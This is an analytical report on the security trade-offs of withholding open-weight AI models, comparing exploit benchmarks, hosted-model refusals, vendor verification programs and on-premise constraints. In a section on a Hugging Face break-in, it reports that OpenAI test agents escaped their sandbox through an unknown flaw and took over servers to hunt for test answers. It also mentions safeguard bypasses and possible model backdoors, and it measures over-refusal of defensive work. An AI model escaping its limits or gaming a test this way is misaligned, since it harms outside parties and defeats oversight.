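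Those seven exploits alone would not let an attacker take over someone's computer. The institute tested V8 on its own, but a real browser has further protections that an attacker would also have to defeat. The flaws were also already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, or even working exploits.

The security research firm Irregular instead tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks, using 13 scenarios in simulated networks where the model had to choose a path, move between machines and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun making similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. So GLM-5.3 looks closer to the leading models at writing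 a single exploit than at completing a whole attack.

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. An attacker who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening and monitoring, which leaves only the training. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's training was unreliable. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused any of 10 exploit-writing tasks that didn't state one. CAISI treats such results as a minimum for how easily people can misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Sophisticated attackers would remove them anyway, so weak refusals mainly help people who wouldn't know how.

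### Finding a flaw and being shown one

ExploitBench leaves out a difficult part of the work, because the model can see from the patch where to look. Anyone hunting for an unknown flaw has to search a large program without that hint. Any test that gives a small open model the relevant piece of code and has it identify the flaw has the same limitation. Success there doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw by itself, and GLM-5.3's score doesn't show that it could repeat the discoveries that made Mythos Preview famous.

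But some attackers do start with a patch. When a software company publishes a fix, anyone can study it and attack the machines that haven't installed it. ExploitBench imitates that job quite well, apart from the missing browser protections.

To test how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws, Irregular planted some in open-source code and asked the model to identify them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had memorized, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to support a finding it had already made. A model that has memorized the original code can spot a planted flaw because the code has changed, but this doesn't work for a real undiscovered flaw, which is also in the original. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so their scores on such tests may also be too high.

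### Weaker models in better software

If good software could make up for a weaker model, attackers would lose little by waiting for a stronger one. Hugging Face suggested in April 2026 that it could, and in June the security company AISLE claimed that its AI system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios added that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such models. But AISLE was describing its own technology, and specialists who have built a system for this purpose are not typical attackers. A state agency might be able to build something similar, but a small-time criminal probably couldn't.

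The Japanese institute accidentally produced evidence that a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. In the institute's first run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an exploit for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. It changed three settings that determined how the surrounding software handled the model's reasoning, then tested both models again. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, nearly 14 times its first score, with the same weights. GLM-5.2's average rose only to 3.37.

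The stronger model showed almost none of its ability with bad software, but the weaker model was still not strong with better software. More elaborate software might have helped it more. On AISI's 32-step simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If it stalled because it had trouble sticking to a long plan, software that tracks the plan could help.

The 0.61 is also a reason not to be reassured by a low score. The institute pointed out that people who download a model can change its tools and instructions, so a failure under one set of conditions does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

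### Which attackers a delay affects

State agencies lose the least when weights are withheld. They can combine several routes to capability, they have experts who can get more out of an older model, and they are the most likely to succeed in stealing the weights. Withholding weights is unlikely to keep them out of a target they badly want to reach, but it may limit how many operations they can run at once, because experts are scarce and a better model could do more of their work.

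Many organized criminal groups can steal accounts, rent hardware and pay someone to set up an open model, so a delay deprives them only of the withheld model's advantage over the best one they can get. In August 2026, that advantage was large for writing exploits but presumably much smaller for fraud or routine break-ins with stolen passwords, since an older model is good enough for those. Withholding weights slows these groups most when the model is far ahead of every rival's open release, and then only in work where they need the improvement.

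Opportunistic attackers wait for the whole delay, because they won't distill or steal a model and are the least likely to get past a hosted model's safeguards. Even after the release, most of them can't run a model that needs a rack of data-center chips, so they may have to wait until somebody sells cheap access to it. Delaying the weights also delays any such service, which can't start without them.

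It is less clear how much harm withholding the weights prevents. Sanabria observes that years-old flaws still give opportunistic attackers enough to exploit, which suggests that they can manage without a better model for now. However, many published flaws have no ready-made exploit that an unskilled attacker could use. A model that can write one for around $100 would give these attackers many more flaws to choose from, and they have no easy way to get that skill while the weights are withheld.

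## What hosted models give security teams, and where they fail

When OpenAI or Anthropic puts a strong hosted model on general release, any security team with an account can start using it that day instead of waiting months for open weights of similar ability. This is the most direct reply to the objection that delaying open weights slows defenders as much as attackers.

Hosted models work well for routine security tasks. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), customers can use its ordinary models to review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts without special permission. Providers block ordinary users from much of the defensive work that looks like attacking, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable or taking malware apart, but they run programs that let vetted defenders do it.

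### Early access and verification

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the most selective. It began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the 11 founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and all the participants shared $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic picked organizations whose code many others rely on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

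In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The program's 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number. This share understates the program's reach, because everyone who installs a partner's fix to widely used software benefits. But those fixes don't help a hospital work out whether an intruder is already in its network.

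Just Security listed poorly funded schools, hospitals and utilities among those left out, along with European governments, and reported that the White House was resisting a plan to add 70 organizations. The June expansion added more than 70, including healthcare and water organizations, so part of this criticism is out of date, but most small, poorly funded organizations are still left out.

The Cyber Verification Program is open to far more people. Anthropic divides it into three tiers:

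| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

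A volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply for the first tier with a paid account and a government photo ID. An organization must also use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least once a week. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and some organizations can't accept that requirement.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels, according to Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorized security work. Daybreak Red adds specialized models for riskier research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI designed for requests that general-purpose models often refuse. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest in the $1 billion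 of subsidized access that OpenAI is spreading over six months, but registering does not guarantee access.

Both companies also let security firms use their strongest models on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco among its partners. The customer gets the findings but not access to the model. This could suit an organization with no security staff, which would not know how to use the weights.

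Anthropic widened access to its Mythos-class models in steps during 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the August step.

| Date | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview |
| From June 2 | About 150 more partners | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | The public | Fable 5, which blocked most hacking-related work |
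| August 21 | Claude Enterprise customers | Results of code scans by Mythos 5, with suggested patches |
| October 6 | Verified organizations and individuals | Mythos 5.1, with some safeguards relaxed |

A small security team outside Glasswing waited six months to work directly with a Mythos-class model from Anthropic. By then it could already have downloaded GLM-5.3, an open-weight model in the same range as Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

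OpenAI was quicker to give security teams access. When Daybreak launched in May, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was offering security professionals GPT-5.5 with "Trusted Access for Cyber" for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on hard hacking puzzles but worse at writing exploits. A team that could get verified by OpenAI had a good substitute within about a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, so it had much less to lose from a delay in open weights.

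### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in, and the hosted models it tried first refused much of the work. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI (2026) says it reduced its models' refusals and left off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers in order to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked on ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. They had no direct internet access and were supposed to install software only through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network.

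OpenAI described the sequence in a technical report published in August. On July 8, agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which got them onto the internet. They looked for the test's answers and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. On July 10, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could read them. On Saturday, July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose secret files when they processed it.

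Agents soon ran their own commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one server to having administrator access to several clusters of machines. By July 13, when the break-in ended, they had run code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face caught the break-in with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick real warnings out of daily noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team then had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events to learn what had happened in what order, which credentials the intruder had touched and which actions were decoys.

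The team first sent this work to hosted models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. By its own estimate, it finished in hours what would usually take days. A fuller report later that month identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

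Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who the intruder was. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and announced the link the next day. It also added Hugging Face to its trusted access program.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts people trying to secure software. Withholding open weights would not have slowed the intruder, which was using closed models whose owner had turned the safeguards down. The investigators did their work with an open-weight model.

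But nobody ran the same logs through both GLM-5.2 and a hosted model that was willing to help, and a verified account might have produced a faster or more accurate analysis. "A large part" is too vague to give a refusal rate, and both hosted models came from one company with unusually strict safeguards. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it distributes them, although OpenAI's account confirms that it was using them for the investigation. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready to run on your own machines before an incident.

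The break-in doesn't show that Hugging Face needed the newest open weights either. GLM-5.2 was about a month old, but if Z.ai had held it back until August, Hugging Face could have used an older open-weight model.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested models on 17 practice investigations with a total of 94,948 log events. Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of what the experts' solutions contained, compared with 89% for the open-weight DeepSeek V3 and 81% for Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. The investigations came from public puzzles, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Still, if older open-weight models do nearly this well on real cases, delaying open weights by a month would hardly matter to an investigator.

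The models differ much more on harder tasks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 81% on malware tasks of medium difficulty or above, while DeepSeek's reasoning model scored under 50%. On complex network forensics, all three sizes of Llama 3.1 scored under 20%. Investigators who depend on open weights would feel a delay most in cases like these. A hosted model did best in both studies, so an investigator whose provider allows the work may well be better off using a hosted model than open weights.

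### How often hosted models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides the best measurement of refusals. It used 2,390 real examples from a competition in which student teams defend networks against attack. The models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused 34.3% of requests for help with malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system, which is clearly defensive work because it means closing off ways for an attacker to get in.

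Telling the models that the user had permission made refusals more common. The researchers suggest that the models treated this explanation as a sign of bad intent. Models also have no way to check whether such a statement is true. An honest investigator therefore can't count on persuading a model to help during an emergency.

These requests came from students, and the paper appeared in March 2026, before Fable 5 and the current verification tiers. Refusal rates may be quite different for professionals using today's models. But reports of the problem have continued. In August, Bianco (2026) complained in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models were getting in the way of live incident response. Bianco writes for the threat research group at Cisco, one of OpenAI's Daybreak partners, so the complaint extends to companies with special access. A month later, TechTarget's *Security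 vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported that refusals were pushing security vendors toward combining several models and hosting open-weight ones themselves.

Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and that Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected it to frustrate users. When the classifiers block a request, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards.

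### Whether vetting would stop the refusals

Many refusals happen because the provider can't confirm from a prompt that the user is an investigator. Once the provider has verified the user's account, it can relax the classifiers for that account. Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face needed done.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, but OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. A team that applies after detecting an intrusion may get its answer after the intruder has left. Verification works for organizations that arrange it in advance, which are probably the ones that were already well prepared. As Anthropic described its program in July, it covered only Opus and Sonnet, so Hugging Face could not have unlocked Fable through it even if verified.

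A hospital that calls in a security firm can't share its approval with the firm. The firm has to join the program itself and then get separate permission to work for customers, which takes about a week. Anthropic also warns that verified users will still run into some refusals of permitted work. It doesn't say how many, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem verification solves.

Expanding the Mythos program to hundreds of thousands of members would create many more weak points. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorized access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors when the program had only about 50 partners. Anthropic's answer is to give most users only results, such as a patch, because someone who can't prompt the model can't easily steer it toward an attack. But an investigator with 17,000 strange log entries needs to ask questions and follow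 up on the answers, which a finished scan of the company's code doesn't allow.

Better classifiers might help people who never apply. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), from Irregular and the University of Zurich, argue that providers should judge a request by its technical content instead of its topic or the user's stated purpose. They propose weighing five things: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm it could do, how technically complex it is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. By that standard, a model should usually agree to put an intruder's old commands in order, since the answer gives an attacker very little, but refuse to turn the same commands into a working exploit.

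Defenders who prepare for emergencies can largely overcome refusals without open weights. Open weights would not obviously help an organization that hasn't prepared, because it would have to find suitable hardware and get a very large model running during the attack.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A provider can also withdraw a hosted model, or a government can force it to. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

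Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

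A US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so most of what is known about its wording comes from Anthropic.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same exploit task, and all of them could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's results are right, the order kept very little capability away from attackers.

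On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the shutdown at 18 days, slightly longer than the two weeks Z.ai held back GLM-5.3.

The shutdown probably did little damage to security work. The models were three days old, so few people had probably come to depend on them, and Fable 5 blocked most hacking-related requests. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 but presumably kept Mythos Preview. The same order would be much more serious if hospitals had built their monitoring around the model for a year.

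It does expose a gap in Commey's equations, which don't allow for a group losing a substitute it has found. A defender who relies on a hosted model can lose it overnight and have to start looking again. This can also happen on a smaller scale. Every administrator counts toward the 75-user limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier, and if an organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds that limit, all its teams there lose their special access until the number comes back down. A company that adds people in a hurry during an attack could easily go over the limit.

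Vetting would not have prevented the June shutdown, because the order covered foreign nationals however trustworthy they were. If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans and cut off only foreigners. That would have helped American defenders but not a hospital in Germany. The fix that ended the shutdown was a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. It may have caused some of the refusals that Hugging Face met two weeks later.

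Using more than one provider is a sensible precaution, but a single government can restrict several of them. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in the same period, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Downloaded weights give much better protection against a shutdown. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the shutdown began, and R Street argues that American restrictions push users toward such models. But a team that loses its hosted model for 18 days can use six-month-old open weights as a backup if they are good enough for its most urgent work. Delaying new weights makes the backup somewhat worse, but it would stop improving only if open releases ended permanently.

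### Changing the model

Some defenders want to alter a model as well as use it. A bank, for example, might fine-tune a model (train it further) on years of its own network logs, in which analysts have marked the suspicious events, so that the model learns what is normal at that bank. If the model is hosted, the bank is limited to the kinds of fine-tuning the provider sells, and it may have to start again when the provider retires the model. Open weights would let the bank fine-tune the model however it likes and keep the result for as long as it wants.

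This complaint has the least evidence. R Street points out that users can fine-tune GLM-5.2 and run it locally, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that people can cheaply adapt open models to local needs. Neither compares a fine-tuned detector with a hosted model on the same task.

However, a delay may do little harm here. A detector may have to read millions of events a day, so it needs to be cheap and fast, and a small open-weight model released last year may suit it better than the largest new one. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary, either. With retrieval, the bank could find similar events in its own records and give them to a hosted model along with the question, provided that it was allowed to send them. Claude Sonnet 4 got its 94% in a system of this kind.

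Companies that want to build security products face a clearer restriction. Anthropic will approve services in which a firm's staff use the model and deliver finished work, as well as some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. A start-up can't use Anthropic's special access to build an assistant that lets hospitals query their own logs, but it could build one on GLM-5.3 without asking permission.

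In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that this kind of building matters more than the model alone. Saxe thinks the hard part is getting a capable model to do defensive work reliably, which will take experiments by company engineers, students and hobbyists as well as the big security firms. That is plausible, but it is an argument for wide access, much of which providers could supply by approving more kinds of products. Fine-tuning is different, because vetting a bank doesn't give it a model it can retrain. The provider would also have to offer fine-tuning on its strongest models, and the bank would have to be willing to share its logs.

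## Organizations that must keep data on their own machines

A security team's logs can contain patients' names, working passwords or a map of the machines that run a power plant. Some organizations aren't allowed to send such data to an outside company, and others have decided not to. They need a model that runs on-premise, meaning on machines they control. Some of those machines are on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the outside. A hosted model can't replace open weights for these organizations unless the provider installs it where the data is kept.

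How much these organizations need open weights depends on what stops them from using a hosted model. Sometimes a law forbids using one. More often, a law allows it on conditions the provider can accept in a contract, or no law applies and the organization is following its own policy.

### What the rules require

| Data or setting | Main rule | What it requires | What stops hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
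| Classified information, US | Executive Order 13526 | Everyone with access needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know" | A legal bar, except on clouds the government has approved for secrets |
| Military technical data, US | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Releasing the data to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the US | A legal bar for most services, though one staffed only by US persons can comply |
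| Criminal-justice records, US | The FBI's CJIS Security Policy | Background checks for staff who can see the records, a signed security addendum, storage in the US or Canada | Conditions a contract can meet |
| Health records, US | HIPAA Privacy Rule | The provider must give "satisfactory assurance", in a written contract, that it will protect the records | A condition a contract can meet |
| Personal data, EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Outside processors must offer "sufficient guarantees", and transfers abroad need an approved legal basis | Conditions a contract can mostly meet |
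| Bank systems, EU | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks "remain fully responsible", and contracts must cover data location, audits and exit | Conditions a contract can meet |
| Industrial control systems | Security standards, such as those for the North American power grid | Operators must limit and justify connections to control networks | Mostly internal policy |

Only the rules in the top two rows come close to a ban. ITAR has an exception for data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, which lets companies store it on ordinary cloud servers. But a hosted model can only read a document once it has been decrypted, so the exception is little help with AI.

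HIPAA lets American hospitals share records with a model provider that signs the right contract. If a real one had rules against hosted models, like the hospital in the invented example, it would probably have written those rules itself. The contract may still be hard to get for security work, because a hospital's lawyers might refuse the data retention that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires, even if HIPAA permits it.

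Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. Article 48 of the EU's GDPR recognizes such an order only if it rests on an international agreement, though the transfer may be allowed on another legal basis. A provider could therefore face conflicting legal duties, which a contract with its customer can't remove. Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

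DORA pushes banks toward open weights less directly. It requires a bank to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important function, and to be able to carry out that plan without disrupting its business. A downloaded model could serve as the fallback, even if it isn't the newest.

Operators of industrial machinery usually isolate it from outside networks because a mistake could hurt someone, and they worry more about the live connection than about the data. They can often copy the machinery's logs to another computer and analyze them there with a hosted model. They need a model inside the plant only if it has to monitor the machinery continuously.

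The difference between law and policy matters most in an emergency. If an intruder is in the network, a hospital's managers can waive their own rule within an hour, but not a law. Until they waive it, the internal rule delays the hospital as much as a law would.

### Closed models that come to the data

Cloud companies run separate data centers for customers that must follow strict data rules. US citizens operate Amazon's GovCloud on American soil, which helps customers comply with ITAR, the US arms export regulations. In January 2026, Amazon also opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany with its own European staff. Because Amazon is an American company, that cloud may not settle the conflict over foreign orders to hand over data.

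Some providers install closed models on isolated hardware. Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, servers that a customer can keep in its own building and run with no connection to Google. It announced the offer in April 2025 and released the air-gapped version that August. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in May 2024. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also sells private installations.

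The agencies got GPT-4 about 14 months after OpenAI released it. AISI's latest estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. If closed models still took 14 months to reach isolated networks, a defender on an air-gapped network would get a given capability sooner by downloading open weights. But the GPT-4 example is old, and the wait for current models may be much shorter.

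An isolated installation also costs far more than a subscription because its hardware serves only one customer. The provider can see much less of how the customer uses the model, so it has a reason to sell only to customers it trusts. A rural clinic probably can't arrange such an installation, though an intelligence agency probably can.

Confidential computing might suit smaller organizations better. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. Before sending anything, the customer can check a signed record, produced by the chip, of the software it is running. Nvidia's data-center chips have supported this since the H100. In principle, a hospital could use a hosted model this way without showing its logs to the provider.

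Confidential computing would prevent the provider from looking for misuse unless it ran its monitoring inside the same protected area as the data. It also can't satisfy rules about which country the data is in or who may operate the machine, and it doesn't help organizations whose networks have no outside connection.

### Downloadable and usable

Organizations with none of these options need open weights and hardware that can run them. The biggest open models are much too large for an ordinary server. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

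Moonshot recommends 64 specialized chips, or GPUs, for running a busy service, but a security team can manage with fewer. Northflank, a company that helps customers host models, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X GPUs as the easiest setup, and AMD confirmed that one copy of the model runs on eight of its chips. Each of these GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working space.

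Kimi-K3 is harder to run on older hardware. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports needing two servers with eight GPUs each, because eight H200s have only 1.13 terabytes of memory in total. It also reports that one of the two programs tested failed because of a memory bug.

On release day, vLLM could offer only prepackaged versions of its software for Kimi K3, because it relied on several unfinished components. An air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, would have to inspect the software and those components and carry them in by hand. A cautious site would probably wait for the finished versions.

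Small models avoid most of this trouble. OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b to run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Google's Gemma 4 31B takes up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The price is capability. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gives scores from June on an index that combines many tests:

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Score, June 2026 |
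|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 53.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 47.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 33.3 |

A hospital with one 80-gigabyte GPU could therefore run a model that scored 39, while the best open-weight model scored 54. A much larger model doesn't help that hospital until somebody makes a version that fits on its GPU, so delaying the larger model's weights doesn't hurt the hospital in the meantime.

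Attackers face the same memory requirements, but they can rent GPUs by the hour or hijack someone else's cloud account. A defender who must keep data on their own machines has to buy the hardware, and a server with eight top-end GPUs typically costs several hundred thousand dollars. Even when both sides can download a model on the same day, these defenders are usually slower to get it running.

In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) reports on guidance urging organizations to verify an open-weight model's origin before testing it, and then to add their own safety controls. With a hosted model, the provider does much of this work.

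These steps affect how much a delay holds an organization back. Commey points out that steps that can run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, but when each must follow the one before, their times add up. Suppose a hospital orders a server that takes five months to arrive, and its staff need two months to check a new model after the weights are published. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the staff finish the check in month 2, but the hospital can't start using the model until the server arrives in month 5. With a one-month delay, the check ends in month 3 and the hospital still starts in month 5. With a six-month delay, the check ends in month 8 and the hospital starts three months late.

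So a short delay may not affect a hospital that is still waiting for hardware. A hospital that already owns the server loses the full length of any delay, because it can't start checking the model until the weights are released. Delays in releasing weights therefore affect organizations that prepared early the most, even though these organizations were the least exposed to refusals from hosted models.

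### Rules about where a model comes from

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and some defenders aren't allowed to use them. In February 2025 Australia ordered its government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. A US defense law passed that December required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems too. The Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts what American companies can export to Z.ai but doesn't by itself stop them from downloading its models.

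Most private companies can still choose whether to use Chinese models. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) wrote in July that there were few restrictions on using them inside the United States. Sherman argues against a broad ban, partly because it would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

Sherman also accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, meaning hidden flaws that someone could exploit later. Running such a model on an air-gapped network removes part of that risk, because the model can't send data to anyone. But the model could still have been trained to overlook a particular intruder or to write subtly insecure code. An agency that protects weapons systems has good reason to worry about this, even without evidence that any released model behaves that way.

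American hosting can expose Europeans' data to US legal orders, but running American weights on their own machines doesn't. If a German bank downloads a model from Amazon and runs it on its own machines in Frankfurt, it sends no data to Amazon, so a US order to Amazon can't reach the bank's data.

### How far behind the permitted models are

Attackers ignore rules about a model's country of origin. They can get a closed model's capability once a Chinese open-weight model reaches it, which Epoch AI found takes four months on average. Defenders who must follow the rules have to wait longer, until a permitted model catches up with the Chinese one.

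We can estimate how far a model lags by counting back to the first model with a matching score, as AISI did for hacking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this for general ability and estimates that GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind closed models. The same method can estimate the gap between permitted models and Chinese ones.

In June 2026 Nemotron 3 Ultra became the most capable American open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index, with a score of 47.7. Z.ai had released GLM-5 in February, with a score of 50 according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. If the index didn't change in between, American open-weight models in June were at least four months behind GLM-5, give or take a week.

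It has probably shrunk since then. On December 1 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, its first open-weight model, along with results for 13 models on 12 tests. Here are five of the tests, with the open-weight models that matter most for this comparison:

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | China | China | US | France | US |
| Weights available | November 5 | About the end of August | December 1 | October 29 | By December 1 |
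| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 12.9 |
| ProgramBench | 24.1 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 67.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73.3 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 45.6 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own test) | 58.6 | 44.3 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 51.3 |

Ergo beat GLM-5.3 on 11 of the 12 tests but lost to Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight of the nine public ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 5 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so a Chinese open-weight model had reached Ergo's level by then at the latest. The extra lag is therefore between one month, counting from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and three months, counting from GLM-5.3. It would be longer if a Chinese model that Amazon left out, such as the original Kimi K3, had already matched Ergo in the summer.

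The day before Ergo came out, the extra lag was at least three months. In Amazon's results, Ergo is the only permitted model that beats GLM-5.3 on most tests. The next closest, Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, beats GLM-5.3 on four of the 12. Most of the recent improvement therefore comes from one release, and the gap will widen again if the next few strong models are all Chinese.

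A European organization that wants a European model is further behind. Mistral's Large 4 did worse than GLM-5.3 on 11 of the 12 tests, even though its weights came out about two months later. Downing (2026) found in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 also ranked behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek on Artificial Analysis' index.

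Adding one to three months to Epoch's average of four gives a total lag of five to seven months behind the best closed models. Amazon's results for closed models are a rough check on this estimate. Ergo beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, on all 12 tests, so by this measure it was no more than about seven months behind. Claude Opus 5.5, which was available by October, beat Ergo on 10 of the 12, so Ergo was at least two months behind.

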